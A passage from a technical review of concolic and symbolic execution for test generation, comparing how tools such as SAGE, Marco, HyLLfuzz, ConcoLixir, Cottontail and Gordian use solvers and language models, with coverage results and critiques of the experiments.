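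*Marco* (Hu, Duan and Yin, 2024) measured divergences in SymCC on four programs that inspect compiled files, starting from 1,000 inputs for each. Of the 56,243 inputs the solver produced, 16,151 (about 29%) left the predicted path. The rate was 13% for one program and 49% for another. Many branches never caused a divergence, while others constantly did. The programs and tools differ too much from those in the SAGE study to show whether the problem has become less common.

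Some divergences result from a deliberate shortcut. To keep queries small, several tools give the solver only those earlier conditions that share data with the target branch. If this smaller set has no solution, *optimistic solving* drops the earlier conditions too and solves the target condition alone. The resulting input may well diverge, but the tool can continue the attempt after the first query fails.

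### Remedies

One remedy is a search that tolerates divergences. A depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying others, can loop if new inputs keep following an old path. One of SAGE's depth-first searches ended after 18 minutes because the tool had concretized a single bitwise operation. SAGE's usual search creates many inputs from each trace and ranks them by how much new code they reach. An input that follows an old path scores zero and goes to the end of the queue. Despite the divergences, Godefroid, Levin and Molnar used SAGE to find more than 30 new bugs in large Windows applications.

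Marco, a tool by Hu and colleagues, counts how often inputs meant to take each branch did so. It gives priority to branches where a new input is likely to succeed and lead to unexplored code. It still tries branches with few attempts, since their success rates are uncertain. Marco covered 13% more of the programs' branch connections on average than SymSan, the tool it extends. That gain comes from the whole design, which also considers far more branches, so it doesn't show how much the counts contributed.

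Godefroid proposes preventing divergences with *sound concretization*. Whenever the tool replaces an expression by a concrete value, it also fixes every input in that expression. In the tag example, it would add the condition that the tag equals AB-1234. The solver could still find n = 34 and n = 37. The search for a tag beginning with Z would have no solution, so the tool wouldn't waste a run on "Z". But it would also never find ZB-1234, which passes all four tests. Another practical drawback is that the tool must detect every place where its formulas are imprecise.

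Fixing the inputs can prevent the tool from finding an easy bug. Suppose a function continues if x differs from hash(y) and then crashes if y = 10. After a run with y = 42, ordinary concretization ignores how the hash depends on y and tries y = 10. This will very likely trigger the crash, because x is unlikely to equal hash(10). Godefroid calls this lucky case a "good divergence". Sound concretization fixes y at 42, so it never tries y = 10.

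Some tools postpone conditions that the solver can't decide. The one in Dinges and Agha's *Targeted Test Input Generation using Symbolic–Concrete Backward Execution* works backwards from the target. In their example, the target requires x + 23 = 8192 and sin(u) > 0. The solver finds x = 8169, and the tool then runs that part of the program repeatedly, adjusting u until the sine is positive. This search relies on measuring how close each attempt comes, so a pattern test that returns only true or false gives it little guidance. A language model could instead write another tag.

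A tool can also limit what it concretizes. *Sound and Complete Concolic Testing* discusses a program that passes its own date-comparison function to a library's sorting routine. The sorting can run on concrete values while the tool still traces the comparison function, which contains the bug.

Godefroid's more ambitious proposal, *higher-order test generation*, keeps the unknown function in the formula as a named symbol. Let m(tag) stand for the result of the pattern test. The path constraint is then that m(tag) is true, 3n > 100 and n mod 7 = 2. In an ordinary query, the solver can choose the function as well as the inputs, so it could return an empty tag by making m true for it, whether or not the real test accepts it. The tool therefore searches for inputs that satisfy the constraint for *every* function consistent with the results observed so far. The run showed that m("AB-1234") is true,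 so AB-1234 with n = 37 qualifies.

This single observation doesn't help with the extra test on the letter Z, but Godefroid suggests that a tool could also keep the results of earlier runs. If a model had suggested ZK-0071 and a run had confirmed that it matches the pattern, the solver could use that tag.

Sometimes the tool needs another run to collect a missing result. Suppose reaching a target in a function requires x = hash(y) and y = 10. The solver can plan to set y to 10 and x to hash(10) without knowing the value of hash(10). The tool runs the program once with y = 10 and records the hash, say 66. It then runs the program with x = 66 and y = 10 and reaches the target.

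Recording every unknown function this way would be impractical for large programs. A single traced run of Excel executes nearly a billion instructions, and functions such as memory allocation depend on hidden state as well as their arguments. Godefroid therefore recommends the method for a few functions that the user names. He tried a simplified version on a small parser that recognises keywords by their hash values. The parser hashes all its keywords when it starts, so the tool could record each keyword with its hash and look up which one produced a required value. This steered runs through the keyword checks, where ordinary concolic testing had done no better than random inputs.

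## Controlled experiments in which the model suggests inputs

Running the program shows whether a single suggested input works. Experiments are needed to measure how often a model's suggestions work and how much they add to a search that already uses a solver.

### How often an input follows the intended path

*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* measures the success rate on 210 Python solutions to LeetCode programming puzzles. The researchers ran the solutions on the puzzles' example inputs and recorded the statements executed, the outcome of every branch and the number of passes through each loop. This gave them 509 paths, averaging 233 statements and 103 branch decisions. Since every path came from a real run, a correct answer always existed.

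The researchers gave each of 14 language models a path and asked it to write an input that would follow that path. They then ran the program on the model's input and counted a success only if the new trace was identical to the original.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 65.6%, followed by Qwen3-thinking with 65.0% and DeepSeek-R1 with 64.4%. All three are reasoning models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 46.8%, and the smaller of two Gemma 3 models scored 11.4%. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may well do better.

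Success depended heavily on path length. On paths with fewer than ten branches, the best ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models. On paths with 10 to 50 branches, the best reasoning models had success rates above 60%, while the ordinary ones fell below 40% once a path had more than 30 branches. On longer paths, even the strongest models were mostly below 40%.

The models also relied on the detail in the recorded trace. Removing the loop counts and branch outcomes from the prompt lowered o4-mini's score from 65.6% to 20.0%.

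Two of the researchers read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 50 of its 180 failures and looked for the first mistake in each. The model had misunderstood a Python library function in 13 cases and misread a loop in seven. Only one failure began with an arithmetic error. In one example where DeepSeek-R1 succeeded, it finished by working through the program again with its proposed input. This can catch a slip, but a model that is wrong about what a library function returns will probably repeat the mistake. Running the program avoids this problem because it uses the real function.

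A second experiment tested claims that a path is infeasible, meaning that no input can follow it, which no single run can check. The researchers extracted paths from the structure of 120 other programs without running them, so the collection included infeasible paths. Two of the researchers labelled the paths by hand. In one test, six models had to separate 307 feasible paths from 258 infeasible ones.

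DeepSeek-R1 correctly labelled 96.5% of the infeasible paths, but it also labelled 72% of the feasible ones infeasible. All six models wrongly ruled out more than half of the feasible paths, so a search tool that used any of them to discard paths would have lost most of the feasible ones. The lowest rate was 53%, for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3. Labelling every path feasible would have given 54% accuracy, and two of the models scored lower.

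The researchers also tested the models on 255 functions from public Python projects whose existing tests covered them only in part. The models had to write complete tests, and their main difficulty was producing tests that ran. o4-mini did best, but only 53.7% of its tests ran successfully. Adding its tests to the existing ones raised line coverage from 81.1% to 86.5%. When the prompt left out the list of paths to cover, o4-mini still reached 85.9%, so the list made little difference.

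### When a near miss is good enough

A tool designed only to reach new code doesn't need an input that follows one exact path. *Large Language Model assisted Hybrid Fuzzing* (Meng, Duck and Roychoudhury, 2024) presents HyLLfuzz, which is based on this idea. It works alongside AFL, a widely used fuzzer that randomly alters inputs and keeps those that reach new branches.

If AFL finds nothing new for 90 seconds, HyLLfuzz selects a condition that has so far been only true or only false and runs an input that reaches it. It uses the trace to extract the source lines that affect the condition. It then adds an assertion that the condition has the opposite value and prompts GPT-4o to change the input so that the assertion holds.

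In one example, AFL was altering input for the JSON library cJSON and happened to insert `\u`. This made cJSON run its code for decoding four-digit character codes, where AFL got stuck at a branch that accepts only hexadecimal codes from D800 to DBFF. GPT-4o changed the input so that it passed this check.

HyLLfuzz passes the model's answer to AFL without testing it first. AFL runs the input and keeps it only if it covers a new branch. So an input that misses the intended branch but reaches another new one stays in the collection, and AFL can continue from there.

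Meng and colleagues compared HyLLfuzz with QSYM and Intriguer, two tools that combine AFL with a conventional solver. They tested six programs, with ten 24-hour runs each, and report that HyLLfuzz covered 40–50% more branches. However, all the tools started from random inputs, which favours a model that has already learned the JSON and XML formats. SAGE's searches of a media parser showed how much a conventional tool can gain from starting with valid files.

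### When ConcoLixir calls the model

HyLLfuzz uses the model in place of a solver. ConcoLixir, by Chen and colleagues, uses both, and its experiments give some idea of what each contributes.

Before running any code, ConcoLixir analyses the target function and the project's own functions that it calls. It collects their branch conditions, the constants they compare values with, and up to 50 paths through the code. It puts these in a prompt with the source code, and the model returns a set of starting inputs, or *seeds*. ConcoLixir then runs the target function on each seed, using proxy objects, and adds the branch conditions it could negate to a pool.

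The main loop is the usual concolic one, limited to 50 passes, except that the tool requests an input from the model when the solver returns "unknown" or an error.

The tool treats the search as stalled when five solver inputs in a row add no coverage. It then empties the pool and calls the model, and it ends the loop if that doesn't help.

After the loop, the model gets up to three more chances to reach the remaining lines. Each time it succeeds, the solver may make up to 20 further attempts, using conditions from the new runs.

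Throughout, the model just supplies inputs, and only the solver can rule out a path. This division seems wise because the six models in the LeetCode study's second experiment often ruled out feasible paths.

The solver can also be wrong about a path, because concretization may have left a misleading formula. ConcoLixir partly remedies this by listing all uncovered lines in its later prompts, including any behind conditions that the solver has ruled out. If the model suggests an input that reaches a line behind such a condition, running the input shows that the line is reachable.

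### What ConcoLixir gained from the model

Chen and colleagues tested ConcoLixir on three sets of Python functions. They wrote the 22 functions in the first set themselves, each around a particular difficulty such as date formats, credit-card checksums or nested settings. The second set contains 22 functions from six existing libraries, including parsers for web addresses and phone numbers. The third contains all 75 functions and class constructors that met fixed criteria in PyYAML, which reads configuration files, and in the number-theory part of SymPy, a mathematics library. The criteria included having no more than five parameters and being able to take simple values for them. Selecting by fixed criteria left little room for choosing functions that suited the tool.

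The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. The researchers compared the full system with two reduced versions. One used the solver alone and never called the model. The other ran the model's seeds as ordinary tests, with no tracing and no solver. Each version ran ten times on every function, with these average results for line coverage:

| Functions | Full system | Solver alone | Model's seeds alone |
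|---|---|---|---|
| 22 written for the experiment | 93.2% | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| 22 from six libraries | 72.2% | 57.0% | 61.9% |
| 75 selected by rule | 78.7% | 61.7% | 77.3% |

The full system had the highest average in all three sets. Its lead over the solver alone was smallest on the researchers' own functions, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). Many of those functions were easy for the solver, which left little to gain. On the other two sets, the leads were 15.1 and 17.0 percentage points and are very unlikely to be due to chance.

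For the 75 functions selected by rule, nearly all of that gain came from the seeds. Running the seeds without a solver gave 77.3%, 1.4 points less than the full system. In 82% of individual runs on this set, the full system covered no more than the seeds alone.

Individual functions show both patterns. One function written by the researchers uses regular expressions to find phone numbers, e-mail addresses and dates in text. The solver alone covered 31.6% of its lines, while the seeds alone covered all of them, so the solver had nothing to add. Another function looks for anomalies in a list of transactions. The solver alone covered 46.2% of its lines and the seeds alone 70.8%, but the full system covered 91.5%. This is consistent with the aim of re-tracing, which is for a seed to get past an obstacle so that the solver can explore the code behind it.

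Chen and colleagues checked how common the second pattern is by comparing the full system with the better of the two reduced versions on each of the 44 functions in the first two sets. The full system did better on 32, tied on eight and did worse on four. They conclude that the benefit usually comes from the combination.

This comparison is too generous to the full system, though. Suppose a function has 100 lines, and the solver alone covers the first 60 while the seeds alone cover the last 60. Each covers only 60%, but a developer who ran both sets of tests would cover all 100 lines without tracing a seed. A stricter comparison would check whether the full system covered any lines that neither reduced version did.

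### Three functions where the model made things worse

On three of the researchers' own functions, the solver alone covered every line and the full system did not:

| Function | Full system | Solver alone | Seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B03, classifies body-mass index | 86.7% | 100% | 78.9% |
| B15, checks access rights | 77.0% | 100% | 36.0% |
| B16, calculates shipping rates | 87.5% | 100% | 56.7% |

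These functions are easy for the solver, which needed only about half a second for each. The seeds were valid inputs, but some failed the function's first validation check, so the function returned before running most of its code. Chen and colleagues explain that running these seeds changed the order of the search, so the tool used part of its limited budget on conditions from unhelpful runs and reached the useful conditions late or not at all.

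The rule for stalled searches may have added to the problem. After five solver inputs in a row without new coverage, the tool discards its whole pool, including any useful conditions still in it.

As expected from the formal argument, the poor seeds reduced only completeness. That loss still matters in practice, because a developer who added the model to a tool that already covered B15 completely would get worse tests.

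### How much of the gain comes from re-tracing

The full system scores about 10 points higher than the seeds alone on the 22 library functions. That gap can't all be attributed to re-tracing, because the full system also calls the model again during and after the search, and some of the extra lines may come from those later guesses.

A follow-up experiment by Chen and colleagues helps to separate the two. It includes a version that uses the model only for seeds, then traces them and continues with the solver. The paper compares this version with the solver alone, but its figures also allow a comparison with the seeds alone:

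| Functions | Lead over seeds alone: seeds, tracing and solver | Lead over seeds alone: full system |
|---|---|---|
| 22 written for the experiment | 7.6 points | 10.5 points |
| 22 from six libraries | 9.9 points | 13.6 points |
| 75 selected by rule | 6.6 points | 8.3 points |

By this estimate, tracing and solving together account for roughly three quarters of the full system's lead, and later calls to the model account for the rest. The experiment can't separate the contribution of tracing from that of solving, because the solver needs conditions from a trace.

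On the 75 functions, the full system beat the seeds alone by only 1.4 points in the main experiment but by 8.3 points in the follow-up. Its lead over the solver alone hardly changed, at 17.0 and 16.6 points, so the seeds alone must have done much worse in the follow-up. Neither the 1.4-point nor the 8.3-point lead is therefore a precise estimate of what the rest of the system adds.

The follow-up also tested a version without seeds, which called the model only for lines still uncovered after the search had stalled or finished. On the researchers' own functions, it gained 10.6 points over the solver alone, slightly more than the full system's 9.5. That is consistent with the three regressions, since this version calls the model only after the solver has finished the easy work.

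Unequal budgets also weaken the comparison with the solver alone. The solver alone could make 50 attempts, while the full system could make 50 plus up to 60 more in the three rounds after the main loop. The full system also took much longer, averaging 35.0 seconds on the library functions compared with 1.9. Some of that time went on waiting for the model and restarting processes. The experiments don't show how far the solver alone would have got with more attempts, although it may often have run out of conditions to try. The model calls for all 1,190 runs of the full system cost only $1.63 in total.

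Chen and colleagues also ran CrossHair, an independent symbolic execution tool for Python, which averaged only 20.5% coverage on the library functions. This figure is a poor measure of how well CrossHair works when it has enough time, because they counted a timeout as zero coverage and CrossHair timed out in 55% of those runs.

These results all concern line coverage, and a test can execute a faulty line without exposing the fault. If a function contains `return total / count`, any run that reaches that line with a non-zero `count` covers it, but only `count = 0` makes it crash. Line coverage can also miss an untested branch when two branches share a line. Chen and colleagues present their results as evidence about generating inputs, not about finding bugs. They suggest measuring the mutation score next, which means making small deliberate changes to a program and counting how many the tests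 detect.

### Cottontail: letting the model solve the constraint

*Large Language Model-Driven Concolic Execution for Highly Structured Test Input Generation* (Tu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does report bugs. Its tool, Cottontail, tests compiled programs that read XML, SQL, JavaScript or JSON. Cottontail builds on SymCC and collects path constraints from real runs, but uses a language model to solve them.

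A conventional solver does badly on such programs because it does not account for the rules of the document format. It changes only the characters that appear in a constraint, so the new text is the same length as the old one and often invalid. Tu and colleagues collected constraints from four libraries, one for each format, and solved them with Z3. Depending on the library, between 85.3% and 99.9% of the resulting inputs failed to parse. These inputs repeatedly tested the parser's error handling and hardly ever reached the code that runs after parsing.

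Before sending the old text to the model, Cottontail adds one mark for the characters in the constraint and another for a stretch that may grow or shrink. It prompts the model to choose characters that satisfy the constraint and then complete the text so that it is valid. On the XML library Libxml2, this raised the share of parsable inputs from 2.1% with Z3 to 46.0%.

That is a large improvement, but the measure only checks whether the output parses. A model could score 100% by writing valid XML that ignores every constraint.

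The paper's example may show this. The constraint applies to the second character of a JavaScript text that presumably began with "return". According to the paper, this character's code must be at least 57, the code for "9". Z3 outputs "9", which produces "r9turn", while the model outputs "e", which produces the valid word "return".

But the printed formula has 57 as its first argument, which in the standard notation for SMT solvers means that 57 must be at least as large as the character's code. The letter "e" has code 101, so it violates this constraint. This reading also makes more sense in a concolic search, which negates conditions to get ones the old input did not satisfy. Unless the formula is a misprint, the model restored a valid word but did not solve the constraint.

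To catch such mistakes, Cottontail's validator tests whether the model's solution satisfies the path constraint and, if not, replaces it with the conventional solver's value. In the example, on the second reading of the formula, the validator would reject "e" and put back "9", which makes the JavaScript invalid again. The constraint takes priority over the syntax, and the tool checks whether a text parses by running the parser on it. A text that passes the validator can still diverge from the predicted path.

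In tests on eight libraries, Cottontail covered 14.15% more lines than SymCC and 14.31% more than Marco. It also found six previously unknown memory errors, all listed in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. The developers had fixed four by the time of the paper. These errors are better evidence of practical value than coverage is, but they don't show how much the model's constraint solving contributed, because Cottontail also selects constraints differently from the other tools and uses the model to write new starting files. The prompt for the first of these files encourages the model to draw on bugs memorized from past reports.

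### What happens without the check

Tu and colleagues also ran Cottontail with its validator switched off, but they measured only the effect on line coverage, so the experiment doesn't show how many wrong solutions the validator had been catching. The program still ran on every text the model produced, which is the check that soundness depends on.

The experiments with the other tools are similar. HyLLfuzz has no validator, but AFL runs every input. When Chen and colleagues tested the model's seeds alone, they removed the tracing and the solver but still ran the function to measure coverage. None of these experiments measured how many false claims a tool would report if it left the model's claims unchecked.

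The LeetCode experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* compared the traces after the models had answered, so its results can be used to estimate how many false reports a tool would make without that check. If a tool had accepted each of the 509 answers as proof that some input follows the given path in the way the model proposed, about 175 of its reports would have been false with o4-mini and about 450 with the smaller Gemma 3 model. Comparing the traces removes all of these false reports, provided that the tracing works correctly. The rate would probably be lower for claims that an input reaches one particular line, which is much easier to get right than a path with a hundred branches.

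No comparable estimate exists for re-tracing. Researchers could get one by comparing two versions of a tool, given the same seeds and number of solver attempts. One version would take its constraints from the trace and the other from the model's description of the run. The researchers would count how often each version wrongly dismissed a reachable branch. ConcoLLMic, by Luo and colleagues, already has model agents describe the constraints, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with ConcoLixir because ConcoLLMic works on compiled programs and would need a different front end for Python.

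## Controlled experiments in which the model writes helper code for the solver

A suggested input has to satisfy every condition on a path at once, and the LeetCode experiment showed that models succeed less often as paths get longer. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, give the model a smaller task. When the solver can't handle a piece of code, their tool, Gordian, has the model write a short program to help with that piece, and the solver still handles the conditions everywhere else.

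Gordian extends KLEE, a widely used tool that runs C programs on unknown inputs. At each branch that depends on the input, KLEE queries the solver about both sides and follows each side that is possible, whereas concolic tools trace one concrete run at a time. Gordian first runs KLEE with the solver's time limits cut by 90% to find branches that stay uncovered. It prioritizes those that come early and guard a lot of code. For each one, it sends the model the condition, the surrounding function and related code.

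The model then chooses which kind of helper code to write. An *inverse* computes the inputs to the difficult fragment that would produce a given output. A *stand-in* replaces the fragment with simpler code that the solver can handle. For code that uses linked data, the model can write a short list of *shapes*, such as a chain or a ring, so KLEE doesn't have to try every way of connecting the pointers. Bouras and Mechtaev call this helper code "ghost code", a term from program verification for code that supports a proof without affecting what the program does.

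Gordian runs each input it finds on the original program, without the helper code, and counts a branch as covered only if that run reaches it. Wrong helper code can still waste time or make Gordian miss paths that exist, but it can't cause a false report of coverage.

### Working backwards through a hard fragment

Bouras and Mechtaev illustrate the inverse with a function from FDLibM, a widely used C math library. If the absolute value of x is at least 2, the function calculates s = sin(x) and c = cos(x), and later tests whether s · c is negative. Even a version of KLEE built for floating-point arithmetic can't solve the resulting formula.

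Gordian replaces the sine and cosine with two new unknowns, α and β, which can take any value. The conditions on the path then fall into two groups. The *prefix* (here |x| ≥ 2) comes from the code before the fragment and constrains only the input. The *suffix* (here α · β < 0) comes from the code after the fragment and constrains the new unknowns.

The solver starts with the suffix and might return α = 10 and β = −1. No angle has a sine of 10, but the formula no longer contains that restriction. Gordian passes both values to the inverse function that the model wrote, which searches for the x whose sine and cosine are closest to those values and returns about 1.67.

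This x is too small for the prefix, so an optimising solver finds x = 2, the nearest value that satisfies it. Gordian then runs the original sine and cosine on 2 and gets about 0.909 and −0.416. Their product is negative, so x = 2 satisfies both groups of conditions. Running the whole program confirms that this input reaches the branch.

If the product had been positive, Gordian would have looked for the nearest α and β that satisfy the suffix and sent those back through the inverse. It repeats this until the two sides agree, the values stop changing, or the solver finds that one side has no solution. When several variables connect the two sides, minimising a distance can be slow, so the solver instead keeps as many of the suggested values as it can.

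The method tolerates a lot of error. In this example, the solver's first answer was impossible and the inverse's answer broke the prefix, but the loop still ended with a correct input. Each round runs the original fragment on the current guess, which corrects the helper code's mistakes.

Gordian handles only one hard fragment at a time this way. Bouras and Mechtaev describe an extension to paths with several, but they have not yet implemented or tested it.

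### An inverse that leaves out answers

A smaller example shows what an inverse can miss. A program squares a number a, adds 6 and takes the remainder after division by 97. If the result is 42, the program asserts that a is greater than 20. To follow the path on which the assertion holds, an input must satisfy

(a² + 6) mod 97 = 42 and a > 20.

The model's inverse subtracts 6 from 42, then looks for numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 36 when divided by 97. It tries the numbers from 0 to 96 and stops once it has found two: 6, whose square is 36, and 91, whose square is 8,281, or 85 · 97 + 36. The condition a > 20 rules out 6 and leaves 91.

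The paper works out only the path on which the assertion holds. A tester would also want to try the input 6, which makes the assertion fail because it produces the result 42 but is not greater than 20.

Suppose instead that the path requires a > 96, a variation that does not come from the paper. Both listed values now fail, although a = 103 would work, since 103² + 6 = 10,615 = 109 · 97 + 42. Running the original program on 6 and 91 correctly rules out both, but it can't show that 103 is missing from the list.

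The loop between prefix and suffix might not help either. If the program tests a > 96 before the calculation, the optimising solver moves from 91 to the nearest permitted value, 97. The original fragment turns 97 into 6, but the suffix still requires 42, so Gordian runs the inverse on 42 again and gets the same two numbers.

The inverse lists only two of the 955 values of a that give the result 42, counting values up to 46,340, the largest whose square fits into a 32-bit integer. It also fails to meet the paper's own definition, which requires the list for any output to include whatever input produced it. The loop the model wrote ends at 96, which has the same effect on the search as an explicit claim that no larger solutions exist.

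A tool could look for such gaps by testing the inverse in the other direction. It would pick a random a, run the original fragment on it, and check whether the inverse's list for that output contains a. In this example, any a above 96 would expose the problem. Passing the test wouldn't prove that the list is complete, but the test would catch an omission this size almost immediately.

When the loop fails, Gordian returns "UNSAT", which solvers normally use to mean that no values satisfy a formula. Bouras and Mechtaev use it in an "operational" sense, meaning only that Gordian found no solution with its current approximation and budget. The path may still be feasible. This weaker meaning does no harm in Gordian, because Gordian reports only coverage. But if a warning filter such as LLM4PFA were given this result, it would dismiss a correct warning about a bug behind the condition a > 96.

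### Stand-ins and data-structure shapes

Some fragments are hard to invert because they discard information or depend on something outside the program. For these, the model writes a stand-in. It is prompted for code that has the same outputs and branches as the fragment but translates into simpler formulas, such as linear arithmetic. It also writes substitutes for any external libraries or cryptographic routines that the fragment calls.

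KLEE analyses the rewritten program, and Gordian runs the resulting inputs on the original. This catches a stand-in that leads to a bad input, but not one that hides a path the original program can take. For instance, a stand-in for a checksum test might always return "valid". This would help KLEE explore the code that runs after the test passes, but KLEE would treat the error branch as unreachable, even though any corrupted file reaches it in the original program.

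The shapes address a different obstacle. Bouras and Mechtaev use a function that takes a *skiplist*, a linked list with extra pointers that skip over some nodes. The function processes the values in the list only if the list forms a ring. Reaching the processing code requires ten correctly arranged pointers, and KLEE didn't reach it in ten minutes.

The model wrote five arrangements, one a valid ring and four with different faults, such as a broken chain or a skipping pointer that leads to the wrong node. It set only the pointers and left the stored values unknown, so the solver could still choose values to suit the rest of the program. Gordian covered every branch of the function in two seconds.

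The list of shapes is again incomplete. Its only valid ring has four separate nodes, but a single node whose pointers all lead back to itself also passes every test in the function. If the processing step freed four nodes in turn, it would free this one node four times, a serious memory error that the five shapes would not expose. Bouras and Mechtaev acknowledge that the method can miss behaviour that depends on a shape the model didn't write.

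*Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a model rewrite a program without preserving its behaviour. KLEE generates tests from the rewritten program, and the researchers run them on the original to measure coverage. One example is libtiff, a library for TIFF images. A TIFF file begins with "II" or "MM", depending on its byte order. The rewritten program considers only "II" and omits a line that prints a message. It also changes a loop whose length depends on the file so that it always runs 23 times, the most entries that fit into a 300-byte test file. In an hour, these changes raised coverage of the original code from 1,251 lines to 1,660.

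Symbolon also uses the replay to choose which rewrites to keep. It tries rewrites on small programs, where trials take little compute, and scores each by how much the resulting tests improve coverage of the original program. A rewrite that only makes the altered program easier to cover scores zero. The successful ones become instructions for an agent that works on larger projects. Zhu and colleagues report 3.69 times the line coverage of KLEE alone across 32 programs. They also used the method with an existing tool for testing the Linux kernel and found 21 previously unknown bugs.

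The rewrite deliberately gives up completeness. The rewritten libtiff yields no valid file that begins with "MM", so a bug that affects only those files would be missed unless another search covered them. Zhu and colleagues justify the shortcut by noting that the later code in their simplified example handles both kinds of file the same way. That judgement comes from reading the code, and the replay doesn't test it.

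### What Gordian covered

Bouras and Mechtaev compared Gordian with three versions of KLEE and with the agent-based ConcoLLMic. For programs that read structured text, they also compared it with Cottontail. They ran each tool that needs a language model with Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Chat in turn.

The first benchmark consists of 53 small C programs called logic bombs. Each has a marked piece of code, the "bomb", that runs only under a condition chosen to be difficult for symbolic execution. Gordian triggered 50 bombs with Claude 3.7, 49 with GPT-5 and 45 with DeepSeek-Chat. ConcoLLMic triggered at most 35, and the best version of KLEE triggered 21. Gordian's 50 included every bomb that any other tool triggered.

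Every program contains a bomb that some input can trigger, so these results also measure completeness directly. Gordian missed three reachable targets with its best model and eight with its worst. The benchmark has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen it in training. That could inflate the scores of both model-based tools relative to KLEE, but it doesn't obviously favour Gordian over ConcoLLMic.

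The other benchmarks use real software. They include 78 functions from FDLibM and 19 source files from four programs: libexpat, which reads XML; jq, which processes JSON; the calculator bc; and libyaml, which reads YAML configuration files. With GPT-5 as the model, the tools covered these shares of the lines:

| Software | Best version of KLEE | ConcoLLMic | Cottontail | Gordian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
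| FDLibM | 70.2% | 30.6% | not tested | 90.2% |
| libexpat | 14.4% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| jq | 29.8% | 8.6% | 31.7% | 41.0% |
| bc | 44.7% | 6.9% | 48.1% | 69.8% |
| libyaml | 23.7% | 26.3% | 43.9% | 65.6% |

Gordian also came first on every program with the other two models, though sometimes by a small margin. With Claude 3.7, it covered 56.5% of libyaml, compared with 52.4% for Cottontail.

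For FDLibM, Bouras and Mechtaev made a strict comparison that the ConcoLixir experiments lacked. They pooled all the lines covered by the three versions of KLEE and the three ConcoLLMic runs, which together had six times as much time as one Gordian run. The pooled runs covered 78.0% of the lines, while Gordian's weakest run covered 83.3%, so the helper code must have opened up code that none of the other tools reached.

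These differences are probably too large to be due to chance. The researchers repeated the experiment three times with each model on 16 of the source files, and coverage of a single file typically varied by about three percentage points. Averaging over all 78 FDLibM functions reduces the uncertainty to less than one point. The four-point gap on libyaml is less certain because it is based on only a few files.

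Gordian was also much cheaper to run. Model providers charge by the *token*, a unit of text about as long as a short word. On FDLibM with GPT-5, Gordian used 0.54 million tokens and ConcoLLMic used 10.53 million. On the four structured-text programs, Gordian used 0.47 million, Cottontail 2.81 million and ConcoLLMic 14.90 million. ConcoLLMic and Cottontail call the model throughout the search, whereas Gordian calls it only at fragments that block the solver. These fragments occurred about once in every 118 lines, and the calls took 9% of Gordian's running time.

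Like the ConcoLixir experiments, these measure coverage, not bugs.

### What happened to 100 inverses

The coverage figures don't show how often the model's helper code was wrong, since the replay removes the consequences. Bouras and Mechtaev therefore took a random sample of 100 attempts to write an inverse for the logic bombs and recorded where each one first went wrong:

| Outcome | Attempts |
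|---|---|
| The code did not compile or run | 7 |
| The code ran, but Gordian could not use its output | 8 |
| The output had the right form, but the code was not a valid inverse or approximation | 22 |
| The inverse was plausible, but the search did not converge | 18 |
| The inverse led to an input that reached the target | 45 |

A compiler or a check of the output format can find the 15 failures in the top two rows. The 22 invalid inverses are harder to spot because they run and return numbers of the expected kind. They make up about a quarter of the 85 functions that did so. A tool that checked only for usable output would have accepted all 22. Gordian only wastes the effort of writing and testing them.

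The sample slightly understates the waste because it leaves out replies that were cut short or that Gordian couldn't parse. After a failed attempt, Gordian can still reach the path by requesting another inverse or trying another kind of helper code, which is how it could trigger 50 of 53 bombs even though more than half of the sampled inverses failed. It averaged 2.3 attempts for inverses across all the benchmarks.

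The 18 attempts that didn't converge end in an operational "UNSAT". Bouras and Mechtaev inspected them and attribute most to two causes: either no input could follow the target path, or the inverse was too inaccurate for the loop to correct. "UNSAT" is true in the first case but may be false in the second. The audit doesn't count the two cases separately, so it gives no error rate for Gordian's "UNSAT". A user also can't tell from the answer alone which case applies.

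The audit also can't find every omission. In the example with the remainder of 42, the inverse would count as a success because 91 reaches the target, even though the list leaves out 953 other solutions. The sample doesn't include stand-ins or shapes. An audit of attempts would miss the most important failures with shapes, because if the model never wrote a shape, there is no attempt to inspect. To find those gaps, researchers need targets they already know are reachable, as in the logic bombs, or a second tool that reaches lines the first one missed.

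### Why ConcoLLMic scored far lower than in its own paper

In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, who built ConcoLLMic, the tool covered more than three times as many branches as KLEE on average and beat KLEE on both bc and libyaml. In the comparison with Gordian, however, ConcoLLMic covered less than 7% of bc, while KLEE covered nearly 45%.

Bouras and Mechtaev trace most of ConcoLLMic's low scores on structured-text programs to the step before any reasoning about paths, in which a language model inserts logging statements into the source code so that the tool can follow each run. Some functions were too long for the model to reproduce in one reply, and in other places the added statements would have broken the code. Either problem left the whole file with zero coverage. The scores on these programs are therefore weak evidence of how well ConcoLLMic finds inputs once it can trace a program.

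For FDLibM, by contrast, the constraints themselves are a likely cause. Its functions contain long chains of floating-point conditions, and Bouras and Mechtaev argue that a model can't reliably satisfy such a chain by reasoning about the code as a whole. Luo and colleagues got good results on floating-point code, covering 78% of branches, but their test programs were small, at 20 to 242 lines.

Luo and colleagues ran whole programs, starting from sample inputs that came with each project, and counted branches, whereas Bouras and Mechtaev counted lines in selected source files. Starting from valid sample inputs can help considerably, as it did in SAGE's searches of the media parser.

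The choice of model can't explain the gap, since both teams used the same version of Claude 3.7. Lack of time is also an unlikely cause, because Bouras and Mechtaev gave ConcoLLMic 36 hours, not counting the time it spent inserting the logging statements. In its developers' tests, ConcoLLMic stopped once it had gone 30 minutes without progress and still beat tools that ran for 48 hours.

The two papers' results are more consistent than the averages suggest. ConcoLLMic also beat KLEE in the Gordian experiments on the logic bombs and, narrowly, on libyaml. The papers conflict most over bc, where Luo and colleagues inserted the logging statements successfully and generated hundreds of inputs. Each team was testing its own tool against a competitor's, and neither paper has the data to resolve the conflict. A rerun on only the files where the logging works would show how much of Gordian's lead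 comes from its helper code.

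## Audits of a check that the model helps to build

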